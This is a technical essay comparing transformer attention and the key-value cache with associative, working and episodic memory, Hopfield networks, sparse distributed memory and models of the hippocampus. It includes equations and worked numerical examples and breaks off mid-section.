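# Transformer attention as memory: comparisons with associative, working and episodic memory

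## How a transformer stores earlier tokens and reads them back

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence so that each item can use information from the others. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with one stack of layers to process the source sentence and another to generate the translation. Most chatbots today use a later "decoder-only" version, which has a single stack and only continues a text.

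Earlier text affects the next token through an operation called attention. At each new token, the attention layers read vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computed at earlier tokens and the software kept. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and its contents are the model's cached states. Many researchers also call it a memory, but they disagree about what kind. Some compare it to working memory, which holds a phone number while a person dials, and others to episodic memory, the recollection of a particular past event. The model may instead do something closer to looking at its past again. Judging between these comparisons requires knowing how the model writes the vectors and what can read them.

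### One token, one layer

GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, is a convenient example because its dimensions are modest. Pakniyat (2026) writes out the whole computation, including the sizes, in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. For each token in the text, the model looks up an embedding, which is a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector of the same length that encodes the token's position.

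That sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at one token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. None of GPT-2 small's twelve layers replaces the vector, so whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of the network do this to free up room.

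Each layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward step. Information passes between tokens only in the attention step, which runs in parallel units called heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head multiplies the rescaled residual vector by three matrices learned in training to get a query, a key and a value, each a shorter vector of 64 numbers. The query represents the information that the current token's computation can use. The head matches queries against keys, and a token passes on its value when its key matches.

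The head then takes the dot product of the current query with the key at every token so far, the current one included: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, which makes all the weights positive and their sum one. The output at token $t$ is the weighted sum of the values:

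$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{tj}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Vaswani and colleagues pack the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ and write the same thing in one line:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ helps training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, the number of entries in each, so keys with many entries produce large scores. Softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes the gradients extremely small.

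Another matrix maps the outputs of the heads back to 768 numbers, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. The feed-forward step works on one token at a time. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function, shrinks the result back to 768 numbers and adds this to the residual stream as well. After the twelfth layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into 50,257 scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token.

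### An example with three tokens

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one attention head processes the text "Anna slept, she", ignoring the comma. Each key has four entries and each value has two, and training has made a pronoun's query match the keys of names. The query at "she" is (2, 0, 2, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
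| Anna | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (10, 0) |
| slept | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (0, 10) |
| she | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (5, 5) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (9.01, 0.99), which is mostly the value of "Anna" with a little of the other two mixed in. (Without the division by 2, "Anna" would have taken 98 percent of the weight.) The head found this token by the similarity between a query and a key, not by looking in a numbered slot. Real heads are messier than this example. Dhayalkar (2026) points out in *Attention as Binding* that learned keys overlap, a single head often serves several functions, and attention can spread over many tokens, so items interfere with one another.

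An associative memory retrieves items by their similarity to a cue, not by their location. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a traveller for whom the word "Paris" brings back the Eiffel Tower, where Paris is the key and the tower is the value. Attention fits this definition fairly well, and its softmax step has the same form as the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, a mathematical model of associative memory. But "associative" describes how a memory is addressed, and human working memory and episodic memory might both be associative, so the label doesn't settle which of the two attention more closely resembles.

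### What the cache keeps

When a fourth token arrives, say "soundly", the head computes its query, key and value and compares the query with four keys. The three old keys are unchanged. Pakniyat proves that adding a token to the end of a text changes nothing at any earlier position, in any layer. The proof starts from the embeddings, which depend only on each token and its position. In every layer, a mask sets the score of any later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero, and all the other operations treat each position separately. So if the earlier positions enter a layer unchanged, they leave it unchanged. Each new token therefore adds entries to the cache without changing the existing ones.

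In the sentence "The bank was steep and muddy," the model computes its cache entries at "bank" before it processes "steep," and those entries don't change afterward. They leave both the river and money meanings possible, so the model can only resolve the ambiguity at later tokens, in their residual streams and cache entries. A person who hears the sentence may end up with a changed memory of "bank," but the cache keeps the original entries alongside the later ones.

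Entries can disappear, though. To save space, some software deletes entries that seem unimportant. Some models also have layers that attend only to a recent stretch of text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 of the 34 layers in Google's Gemma 3-4B work this way. Neither method alters the entries that remain.

Every layer stores its own record of each token. In GPT-2 small, each token adds 144 key-value pairs to the cache, one for each of twelve heads in each of twelve layers, or 18,432 numbers. Dhayalkar describes each head as a distinct memory channel with its own way of addressing and its own contents. In many newer models, each group of heads shares one set of keys and values, which makes the channels somewhat less separate. Qasim and colleagues report that the cache for Gemma 3-4B takes up 136 kilobytes per token, and over 100 megabytes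 for a conversation of twenty turns.

Each layer can read only the cache entries that the same layer wrote at earlier tokens. Layer 5, for example, reads entries computed from the residual stream as it entered layer 5 at those tokens. The output of layer 9 at an earlier token first affects the entries of layer 10, so the first nine layers at later tokens can't use it. Information can pass to a later token at a low layer and undergo more processing there, or undergo the processing first and pass at a higher layer, but it can't return to a lower layer. The last layer's output enters no cache entry. It yields the probabilities for the next token, and later computation receives it only as the one token that the program picked. This limits the claim that a model can read its earlier thinking. Later tokens have access to much of an earlier token's processing, but only in layers above the one that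 produced it.

Pakniyat shows that the cache and the incoming token together fully determine the model's next prediction. Each cache entry depends only on the weights and the tokens up to that point, so a computer can delete the cache and rebuild it from the token sequence. Qasim and colleagues did this with six small models, and the output tokens were identical.

Normally, the software discards the cache once the model has finished generating, as Zhong and colleagues note, and a new conversation with the same model starts without it. *MemDefrag* (2026) lists several research systems, including MemoryLLM, that instead keep internal states for the long term so that the model doesn't have to process the same material again.

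### Weights, cached states and visible text

People may mean any of three things by a language model's memory, and arguments go wrong when they switch between these meanings. One is the weights, the matrices fixed by training. They hold the information about the world that the model can draw on before it receives any input, and they don't change during a conversation. Zhong and colleagues contrast a celebrity's name, which the feed-forward weights can supply, with the name of a new person just introduced in the text, which has to come through attention.

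The visible text and the cached states are distinct. The text is the token sequence, including anything the model has written, and a user can print it, edit it or paste it into a different model. The cached keys and values depend on both the text and the model, so two models given the same text will compute different ones, and users cannot read them. An experimenter with access to the model's internals can alter the stored vectors without changing the text, and the model's answers may change as a result.

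*MemDefrag* makes the same divisions, which it calls parametric memory (weights), token-level memory (text) and latent memory (cached states and other internal activity). The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) instead separates parametric memory, external storage such as databases, and working memory, which includes both the text in the model's context window and the key-value cache. This grouping may be precise enough for an engineer deciding what to keep and where, but it is too coarse for studying what a model can recover of its own earlier processing, because the text contains only the outcome of that processing.

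### Kinds of memory, and three readings of the cache

Psychologists also distinguish several kinds of human memory. Working memory is a limited store that keeps information available for a current task. *The Integration of Realistic Episodic Memories Relies on Different Working Memory Processes* gives the classical definition, which covers both temporary storage and processing. Episodic memory is memory of a particular past event, with its time and context. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Memory* entry adds a distinctive sense of reliving the event, which ties the concept to consciousness and to a self. *Mathematical modeling of human memory* describes semantic memory as knowledge of facts and concepts, regardless of when or where a person learned them. For example, a person's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France is semantic, and her recollection of the classroom where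 she learned it is episodic.

Semantic memory has an obvious counterpart in the weights. The cached states are harder to place, and there are three readings of them.

On the working-memory reading, the cached states hold information ready for the current task and are discarded when it ends. *AI Meets Brain* takes this view. On the episodic reading, each entry belongs to one position in one text, so when a query picks out an entry, the model retrieves something about a particular earlier moment. On the re-perception reading, the model at a later token perceives the earlier text afresh from a record of it rather than remembering it, as a person might reread her own old letter with no memory of writing it.

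One can accept more than one of these comparisons at once, for different layers or tasks. But they lead to different expectations about how much usable information the store can hold, whether it preserves the order and setting of events, and whether anything the model worked out while reading earlier tokens is used later.

### The case of the questioned word

Suppose someone shows a model a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind. The model's turn consists of the word "bread", which is unrelated to the sentence. The person then asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

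In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked a range of Anthropic's Claude models whether they had intended a one-word reply. The experimenter had chosen the word at random and placed it in the model's turn as though the model had written it. The models typically answered, correctly, that they had not intended it.

It is not obvious how a model could tell whether it produced a word itself, because the cache does not record who wrote it. Given the same preceding text, the keys and values at "bread" are identical whether the model generated the word or somebody typed it in. However, a word the model would have chosen can differ from an arbitrary one in how well it fits the preceding text, so Lindsey argues that the model must in some way estimate how likely it was to produce the word in that context.

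The model could do so by going back to the sentence and working out again what it would have said, or by consulting the prediction it had already formed. At the last token before the reply, it had computed probabilities for the next word. The final probabilities never entered the cache, but the upper layers' entries at that token may well contain an earlier version of them, which the model can access when it later composes its answer. Lindsey treats these two methods as the ends of a spectrum, since attention can also draw on anything in between. Rereading the sentence is what one would expect on the re-perception reading, while consulting the old prediction looks more like remembering, whether it is classed as working memory or episodic recall. Either method could produce exactly the same reply, "that was an accident".

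## Attention as retrieval in a Hopfield network

The update rule of a modern Hopfield network is the same equation as the attention formula only under certain conditions, several of which transformers don't meet. A Hopfield network returns a repaired version of a stored item, but an attention head usually doesn't do this with cached states.

### The network of 1982

The physicist John Hopfield published the original model in 1982, and Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, reconstructs it in detail. The network has $N$ model neurons, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and a memory is one particular pattern of on and off across all of them. The strength of the connection between two neurons follows a rule based on Donald Hebb's proposal that joint activity changes the link between neurons. Each stored pattern strengthens the connection a little if the two neurons agree in that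 pattern and weakens it a little if they disagree:

$$J_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}x_{\mu i}\,x_{\mu j},\qquad J_{ii}=0$$

Here $P$ is the number of patterns and $x_{\mu i}$ is the state of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$. Every connection is a sum of contributions from all the patterns, so no pattern can be read from a single connection.

Recall starts from a cue, such as a damaged version of a stored pattern. The neurons then update one at a time. Each adds up the states of the others, weighted by the connections, and turns on if the total is positive and off if it is negative. Hopfield showed that this process always stops, using a quantity he called energy:

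$$E(s)=-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

When a neuron with total input $h_i$ flips to match the sign of that input, the energy drops by $2|h_i|$. Since the energy never rises and the network has only finitely many states, the network must reach a state where no neuron would flip. Physicists call such a state an attractor, and the set of cues that lead to it is its basin. The proof requires the connections to be symmetric (the same in both directions) and the neurons to update one at a time. If all the neurons update at once, the network can alternate between two states forever.

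Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in a simulated network of 400 neurons and flipped 28 percent of the neurons in one pattern. The network restored the original pattern completely from this cue. Recovering a whole stored pattern from a partial or noisy cue is called pattern completion, and many neuroscientists also attribute it to the hippocampus. The network is autoassociative, meaning it returns the matched pattern itself, whereas a heteroassociative memory returns something linked to that pattern.

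Each additional stored pattern adds noise to the neurons' input during recall. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later calculated that, for large networks and random patterns, retrieval breaks down above about 0.138 patterns per neuron, or some 55 patterns for 400 neurons. The network also has attractors that are not stored patterns. For example, a state in which each neuron takes the majority value from three stored patterns can be stable, so the network may settle into that mixture instead of recalling one of the three.

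### Steeper energy functions

The capacity is low because the energy depends on the square of each pattern's match with the current state. Suppose a network has 100 neurons, and score a match by the number of neurons that agree minus the number that disagree. A perfect match scores 100, and an unrelated random pattern typically scores about 10 or −10. The squares of these scores are 10,000 and 100, so a hundred unrelated patterns can together contribute as much to the energy as the correct one. If the energy used fourth powers instead, it would take ten thousand unrelated patterns to do so.

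Krotov and Hopfield (2016) therefore replaced the square with a steeper function $F$:

$$E(s)=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}F\Big(\sum_{i}x_{\mu i}\,s_i\Big)$$

With $F(z)=z^n$, the capacity grows in proportion to $N^{n-1}$. By a formula that Dehghani derives for recall without a single wrong neuron, 100 neurons can hold roughly 11 random patterns with the square, 360 with the cube and 7,200 with the fourth power. (The figure of 11 is below 0.138 × 100 because the older limit tolerates a few errors.)

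Demircigil and colleagues (2017) went further and used an exponential function, which raises the capacity to about $2^{N/2}$, or around $10^{15}$ patterns for 100 neurons. But as Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, the basins of attraction shrink to nothing at this limit. Every pattern is stable, but the network can't repair a damaged cue, which was its purpose. The simplest way to compute these energies also keeps every pattern separately, so storage grows with each item, as it does in the key-value cache.

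### The continuous update and the attention formula

Ramsauer and colleagues carried the exponential version over to patterns whose entries can be any number, which a neural network trained by gradient descent requires. For a state $s$ and stored patterns $x_1,\dots,x_P$, their energy is

$$E(s)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\exp(\beta\,x_\mu\cdot s)+\frac{1}{2}\,s\cdot s+\text{constant}$$

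The first term, known as log-sum-exp, is a smooth approximation of the largest dot product between the state and any pattern. It makes the energy low where the state matches some pattern well. The second term keeps the state from growing without limit. The larger the inverse temperature $\beta$, the more the best match dominates.

To find the states where the energy is flat, take the gradient. The gradient of log-sum-exp is a weighted average of the patterns, with softmax weights, so

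$$\nabla E(s)=s-\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}p_\mu x_\mu,\qquad p_\mu=\frac{\exp(\beta\,x_\mu\cdot s)}{\sum_{\nu=1}^{P}\exp(\beta\,x_\nu\cdot s)}$$

This is zero when the state equals the weighted average that it produces. The update rule simply moves the state to that average:

$$s^{\text{new}}=\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}p_\mu x_\mu$$

The update cannot raise the energy. Log-sum-exp is convex, so its tangent plane at the current state lies on or below it everywhere. Replacing log-sum-exp with this plane turns the energy into a bowl that touches the true energy at the current state and lies on or above it elsewhere. The update moves the state to the bottom of the bowl, which is no higher than the starting energy, and the true energy there is no higher than the bowl.

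An attention head also outputs a weighted average, $\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}\,v_j$, whose weights are the softmax of the scores $q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$. If the query is the state, the keys are the stored patterns, and $\beta=1/\sqrt{d_k}$, these weights are identical to those in the Hopfield update. The outputs are also identical if every value equals its key. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states this condition in terms of the learned projection matrices: the update gives single-head attention when they are identity matrices, which leave vectors unchanged.

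### Three patterns and a cue

Suppose a network stores the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and receives the cue (0.8, 0.3).

| Stored pattern | Dot product with cue | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.553 | 0.982 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.018 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.8 | 0.112 | 0.000003 |

At an inverse temperature of 1, one update gives about (0.44, 0.34), a blend that is further from the stored pattern (1, 0) than the cue was. At 8, one update gives (0.98, 0.02) and a second gives (0.9996, 0.0004), which is almost exactly the stored pattern.

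In GPT-2 small, $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 8, so $\beta$ is only 1/8. But the patterns in the example have length 1, and real keys and queries are longer. If their 64 entries have variance 1, as Vaswani and colleagues assume when they justify the scaling, each vector has a length of about 8. The dot product of two such vectors is about 64 times that of unit vectors in the same directions, and dividing by 8 leaves a factor of about 8. The sharper column therefore better represents a head of this size, at least before training changes the scale.

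### Where repeated updates end

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. Ramsauer and colleagues describe three kinds of fixed point that the network can converge to, and small changes to the example produce all three.

At an inverse temperature of 8, the network has a fixed point very close to (1, 0), so it can retrieve that single pattern. At 1, repeated updates lead to about (0, 0.44) from any cue. This point is near the average of all three patterns, (0, 0.33), and contains no information about the cue. The network can also retrieve a mixture of similar patterns. If the inverse temperature is 8 and a fourth pattern, (0.98, 0.20), is stored close to (1, 0), the cue (0.8, 0.3) leads to a fixed point at about (0.99, 0.10), halfway between those two patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues call this a metastable state. The inverse temperature would have to rise to roughly 100 for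 the network to retrieve the two patterns separately.

The network also has fixed points that repel nearby states. *On Unstable Fixed Points in Modern Continuous Hopfield Networks* (Beise, 2026) proves that, under certain geometric conditions, these exist between patterns if the inverse temperature is high enough. They lie on the borders between basins. The best-understood case, which Tiňo analysed in 2009, is a set of perpendicular patterns of length 1. With ten such patterns, the network has 1,023 fixed points once the inverse temperature exceeds ten, and only ten of them attract nearby states. The average of all the patterns is the only fixed point when the inverse temperature is below a threshold, which Beise gives as about 2.75 for three patterns, 4.56 for ten and 10.11 for a thousand.

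### Retrieval in one step

An attention head performs one update and stops, so the fixed points matter only if a single update gets near them. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that it does when the pattern is well separated from the others. They define the separation of pattern $\mu$ as its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern:

$$\Delta_\mu=x_\mu\cdot x_\mu-\max_{\nu\neq\mu}x_\mu\cdot x_\nu$$

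If $M$ is the length of the longest pattern and $x_\mu^*$ is the fixed point near $x_\mu$, the error after one update is at most

$$2(P-1)\,M\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\,(\Delta_\mu-2M\max\{\lVert s-x_\mu\rVert,\lVert x_\mu^*-x_\mu\rVert\})\big)$$

In the three-pattern example, every separation is 1, and the cue lies 0.36 away from (1, 0). At an inverse temperature of 8, the bound is 0.43, while the actual error is 0.025. The bound is loose, but it shows that the error shrinks exponentially as separation grows, provided that the cue's distance from the pattern is less than half the separation (for patterns of length 1). When two patterns are nearly alike, their separation is close to zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

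The claim that these networks can store exponentially many patterns depends on the same conditions. With the formula and settings of Ramsauer and colleagues, the guaranteed number of random patterns is over a million for patterns with 64 entries, with a failure probability of 0.001, but only seven for patterns with 20 entries. The patterns in this calculation are also long vectors. Rescaling those with 64 entries to length 1 gives an inverse temperature of about 567, far above the 8 in the example.

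Stopping after one update can also retrieve a pattern that further updates would lose. Suppose a network stores a thousand perpendicular patterns of length 1, the inverse temperature is 8, and the cue is a perfect copy of one of the patterns. The first update puts 75 percent of the weight on that pattern, the second 29 percent and the third 1 percent. After that, the state is nearly the average of all the stored patterns, because the inverse temperature is below the threshold of 10.11.

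Ramsauer and colleagues used this theory to characterise the heads of trained transformers. They found that heads in the first layers mostly average over all stored items and heads in higher layers average over subsets, and neither kind of averaging retrieves a single stored item.

### Values that differ from keys

So far the network has returned the patterns it matched. It can instead return a separate value for each pattern: (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), (−1, 0) for the key (0, 1), and (1, 0) for the key (−1, 0). At an inverse temperature of 8, the cue (0.8, 0.3) still puts 98 percent of its weight on the key (1, 0), but the output is about (−0.02, 0.98). If this output becomes the next cue, it matches the key (0, 1) and produces nearly (−1, 0). That in turn produces nearly (1, 0), and the cycle repeats.

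The memory works correctly at every step but never settles. No energy function could fall at every step, because the states repeat. The values in this example are also keys, but in a transformer a different matrix produces the values. Those values need not be usable for matching, so feeding the output back as a query would usually give arbitrary weights. The output goes into the residual stream instead.

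Ramsauer and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the retrieved pattern by an additional matrix to produce the output. That works exactly when each value is a linear function of its key. A transformer doesn't guarantee this, because it computes keys and values separately from a much longer residual vector. A value can therefore contain information that is missing from its key. For the word "bank," for example, the key could mark the token as a noun while the value contains information about rivers.

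Separate values also make attention weights a poor guide to what a head retrieves. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found many value vectors that receive very little attention but have such large norms that they dominate the weighted sum.

### From one equation to a whole transformer

In a Hopfield network, cues and memories are the same sort of vector, and a stored pattern of typical length matches itself best. Attention computes queries and keys with different learned matrices, so a token's query need not match its own key, and the query for "she" can match the key for "Anna" even though one is a pronoun and the other a name. Retrieval therefore depends on relevance to some further computation, as far as training has captured it, rather than on likeness.

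Poc-López and Aguilera (2024), in *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks*, treat attention as a Hopfield network with asymmetric connections, for which the usual energy argument for convergence fails. They simulated a transformer with one attention layer, on/off tokens and a context of four tokens, and fed each output back as the next input. Depending on the temperature, the model settled into cycles or became chaotic. Language models also feed their outputs back, one chosen token at a time. But the simulation left out the residual stream and the feed-forward steps, so it shows that asymmetric attention can produce cycles and chaos, but not how often this happens in large models.

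Successive transformer layers do not generally amount to successive updates of a Hopfield network. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model*, stress that the equivalence with attention holds only when the retrieval rule runs exactly once. A second Hopfield update would compare the new state with the same patterns, while the next transformer layer compares its query with a different set of keys. That layer also forms its query with a different matrix, from a residual stream that contains the old state and the output of the feed-forward step as well as the new state. A stack of layers therefore performs a series of lookups in different memories, and each lookup may depend on the results of earlier ones.

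The Hopfield equations do not include position. Shuffling the stored patterns does not change the output, and neither does shuffling the keys together with their values in bare attention. Transformers add position separately; GPT-2 small, for example, does so through its embeddings. The equivalence still holds because the keys are still patterns, but "Anna" at the start of a text and "Anna" ten words later become different patterns. A head can recover order only from the content it matches or returns.

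Causal masking, which blocks attention to later tokens, weakens the comparison with Hopfield networks the least. Each token gets its own Hopfield network, which stores one more pattern than the previous token's. Poc-López and Aguilera note that attention therefore sums only over states that occurred at earlier steps, whereas their standard model sums over all possible states. The energy surface changes with every token, so a query that easily retrieved one entry may later match several competing entries, which could be a source of interference between items in language models.

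Dehghani reasonably argues that attention can be exactly equivalent to one update of a modern Hopfield network, but that a transformer is not Hopfield's original 1982 network.

### Similarity, separation and projection

If the energy function doesn't carry over to transformers, it may not be essential to retrieval. Millidge and colleagues (2022) proposed a more general scheme in which an associative memory retrieves in three operations. It computes the similarity between the cue and each stored item, applies a separation function that exaggerates the differences between the scores, and projects the result onto an output by adding up stored vectors in proportion to the separated scores. Under this scheme, the models discussed here differ in how they perform each operation.

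| Model | Similarity | Separation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield's 1982 network | Dot product | None | The matched patterns, then rounded to on or off |
| Continuous network of Ramsauer and colleagues | Dot product | Softmax | The matched patterns |
| Attention | Dot product of query and key | Softmax | Separate values |
| Sparse distributed memory | Number of differing bits | Overlap of two regions | Patterns or separate pointers |

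The 1982 network has a small capacity because it lacks a separation function, which is also the part researchers have the most freedom to change. Softmax never gives an item a weight of exactly zero, so some of the output always comes from bad matches. Hu and colleagues replaced it with sparsemax, which sets the weights of poor matches to zero, and proved a tighter bound on the retrieval error. Their model still has an energy function and can still store exponentially many patterns.

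### Sparse distributed memory

Pentti Kanerva developed sparse distributed memory in 1988 as a model of how the brain might find the best match to a cue. It is useful here because its original design separated addresses from contents. Each pattern has an address, which is a long string of bits, and a pointer, which the memory returns. The memory is autoassociative if the pointer is the pattern's own address and heteroassociative if it is another pattern's address. Bricken and Pehlevan give the alphabet as a heteroassociative example, with *a* pointing to *b*, *b* to *c* and so on, much like the circle of three patterns above.

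The memory contains many storage locations, each with a fixed address. To write a pattern, it adds the pattern's pointer to every location whose address differs from the pattern's address in at most $d$ bits. To read, it collects the contents of every location within $d$ bits of the query and takes a majority vote on each bit. A pattern whose address is close to the query was written to many of the locations being read, so it gets many votes, while a distant pattern gets few or none.

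Bricken and Pehlevan showed that the number of shared locations falls approximately exponentially with the distance between the query and the pattern's address. Dividing each pattern's count by the total across all patterns therefore gives weights close to softmax weights. The approximation requires keys and queries of equal length and a suitable inverse temperature. It breaks down for distant patterns, but these have almost no weight.

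They then checked whether trained models use suitable inverse temperatures. In translation models that rescale every query and key to length 1, the heads had learned values between 10 and 25. This range lies between the best values for tolerating noisy cues and the best values for storing as many patterns as possible. Results for GPT-2 were broadly similar, although the researchers had to infer its inverse temperature from the size of the dot products. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the ideal values assume random patterns and a trained model's keys are far from random. The learned values are also far below the 567 in the million-pattern calculation, so trained heads should not be credited with that capacity.

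Kanerva's model also fits the wiring of the cerebellum fairly well, which led Bricken and Pehlevan to suggest how a brain could implement something like attention. They acknowledge gaps, including how the cerebellum's two kinds of input fibre would synchronise. Kanerva's model also differs from a transformer in that it receives its addresses and pointers ready-made, while the keys and values in every transformer layer after the first depend on the output of earlier layers.

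Attention resembles these associative memories much more in how it reads than in how it writes. Sparse distributed memory adds many pointers together in the same locations, and the 1982 Hopfield network adds all its patterns together in the same connections, so storing a new item in either can corrupt an old one. The key-value cache gives each token its own entries, which later tokens do not change, so similar items can compete only when a head reads them.

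### When the best answer is not a stored item

*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (Smart, Bietti and Sengupta, 2025) describes a task for which a blend is the right answer, whereas in all the models above a blend seems to be a failed retrieval. The prompt contains clean vectors drawn from some distribution, followed by one more vector from the same distribution with random noise added. The model has to output the clean version of the last vector, which is not in the prompt, so even perfect retrieval would not find it.

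The best guess, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is the average of all possible clean vectors $x$, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy vector $\tilde{x}$. If the clean vectors all have the same length and the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, each weight is proportional to $\exp(x\cdot\tilde{x}/\sigma^2)$. This is the softmax formula with an inverse temperature of $1/\sigma^2$. As the number of clean vectors in the prompt grows, attention over them converges to the best guess.

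The example with three patterns shows why this is reasonable. Suppose someone picks one of the three at random, adds noise of variance 1 to each entry and reports (0.8, 0.3). With so much noise, the original could easily have been (0, 1), and even (−1, 0) is possible. The best guess is (0.44, 0.34), which is what the network returned at an inverse temperature of 1. If the noise had a variance of one eighth, the best guess would be (0.98, 0.02).

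Smart and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers on three versions of the task, with clean vectors drawn from flat subspaces, spheres or clusters. Each prompt contained 500 clean vectors with 16 entries each. The trained models came close to the lowest possible error. Training also brought their learned matrices close to multiples of the identity matrix, so the projections that separate attention from a Hopfield network did little more than rescale the vectors. In the cluster version, however, the learned inverse temperature was about 5.1, while the theory gives 10 for clusters with no spread.

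Such a trained layer performs a single step of gradient descent on a Hopfield energy whose stored patterns are the clean vectors in the prompt. Taking more steps can make the estimate worse, because the state may move to a distant minimum that no longer depends on the noisy vector. The three-pattern network does this at an inverse temperature of 1, when it drifts from (0.44, 0.34) to (0, 0.44). Smart and colleagues thus offer a reason why attention corresponds to only one update, because stopping early works better for this task than completing the retrieval. It remains an open question whether deep transformers use several layers to take several useful steps, and language is much less regular than points on a sphere.

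### What kind of memory the equation allows

The mathematics supports calling attention an associative memory. However, a head returns values, which are compressed and transformed versions of the earlier residual stream, and it typically mixes several of them, so it does not restore an earlier state of the model as Hopfield's network restores a stored pattern. If a model does recover an earlier state in full, other parts of the network must help reconstruct it.

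However, the equation doesn't establish whether attention is working memory, episodic recall or re-perception, because it also describes other kinds of memory. Bricken and Pehlevan discuss an experiment in which researchers replaced a transformer's feed-forward layers with additional keys and values that stayed fixed after training, and the altered model performed as well as the original. The same read operation could therefore serve both lasting knowledge in the weights and a cache that disappears when the conversation ends. The two differ in how long the vectors last, what the model encoded in them and what later layers do with the output.

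The same applies to the model that has to say whether it meant to write "bread". A head computes a softmax over dot products and then a weighted sum, whether it reads the entries for the original sentence or whatever remains of the old prediction. Reading the old prediction counts as remembering what the model had been about to write only because of what the values contain.

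## Attention and models of the hippocampus

The attention equation fits too many kinds of memory to show which one attention most resembles. A more specific test is to compare the transformer with the hippocampus, the brain structure that episodic memory most depends on. People have one hippocampus deep in each temporal lobe, and those who lose both form few or no new memories of events. Some researchers argue that the hippocampus finds memories by matching queries with keys, and others have rewritten a model of it as a transformer.

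### The standard account

David Marr proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus quickly stores a simplified record of an event and can later recover that record from a fragment. Later theories divide this work among subregions. Signals from the cortex reach the dentate gyrus, where so few cells fire at once that similar events activate largely different cells, an effect called pattern separation. Cells in the CA3 region connect heavily with one another, which allows pattern completion, the recovery of a whole pattern from part of it, much as in a Hopfield network. *A quantitative theory of the functions of the hippocampal CA3 network* describes how another region, CA1, then passes the completed pattern back toward the cortex.

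In the 1980s Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed the indexing theory, in which the sights and sounds of an event leave traces in the areas of cortex that processed them, and the hippocampus records only which cortical cells were active together. A familiar smell might reactivate a few of those cells, which then reactivate the rest through this hippocampal index. The review *Engram neurons* cites good evidence for this. When researchers silenced the hippocampal cells that had been active during an event, the matching cortical cells no longer reactivated and the animals' recall suffered.

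McClelland and colleagues' 1995 theory of complementary learning systems explains why a brain would need both a cortex and a hippocampus. The cortex learns gradually and represents similar things similarly, so knowledge about one dog extends to others. The hippocampus learns immediately and keeps similar things apart. *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (2025) gives the example of two dogs that a person has seen, which get similar codes in the cortex and quite different codes in the hippocampus.

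### Keys in the hippocampus, values in the cortex

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, restate these theories in the vocabulary of attention. They propose that the hippocampus and surrounding regions store keys and match queries against them, and that matching keys activate values in the cortex. They compare this arrangement to a book, whose index helps a reader find a subject but doesn't explain it.

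The mathematics is older than the transformer. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen described a memory that stores a pair by multiplying every entry of the key $k_n$ by every entry of the value $v_n$ and adding the products to a table of connection strengths, $M$. Reading the table with a query $q$ gives

$$qM=\sum_n (q\cdot k_n)\,v_n,\qquad\text{where}\quad M=\sum_n k_n^{\top}v_n$$

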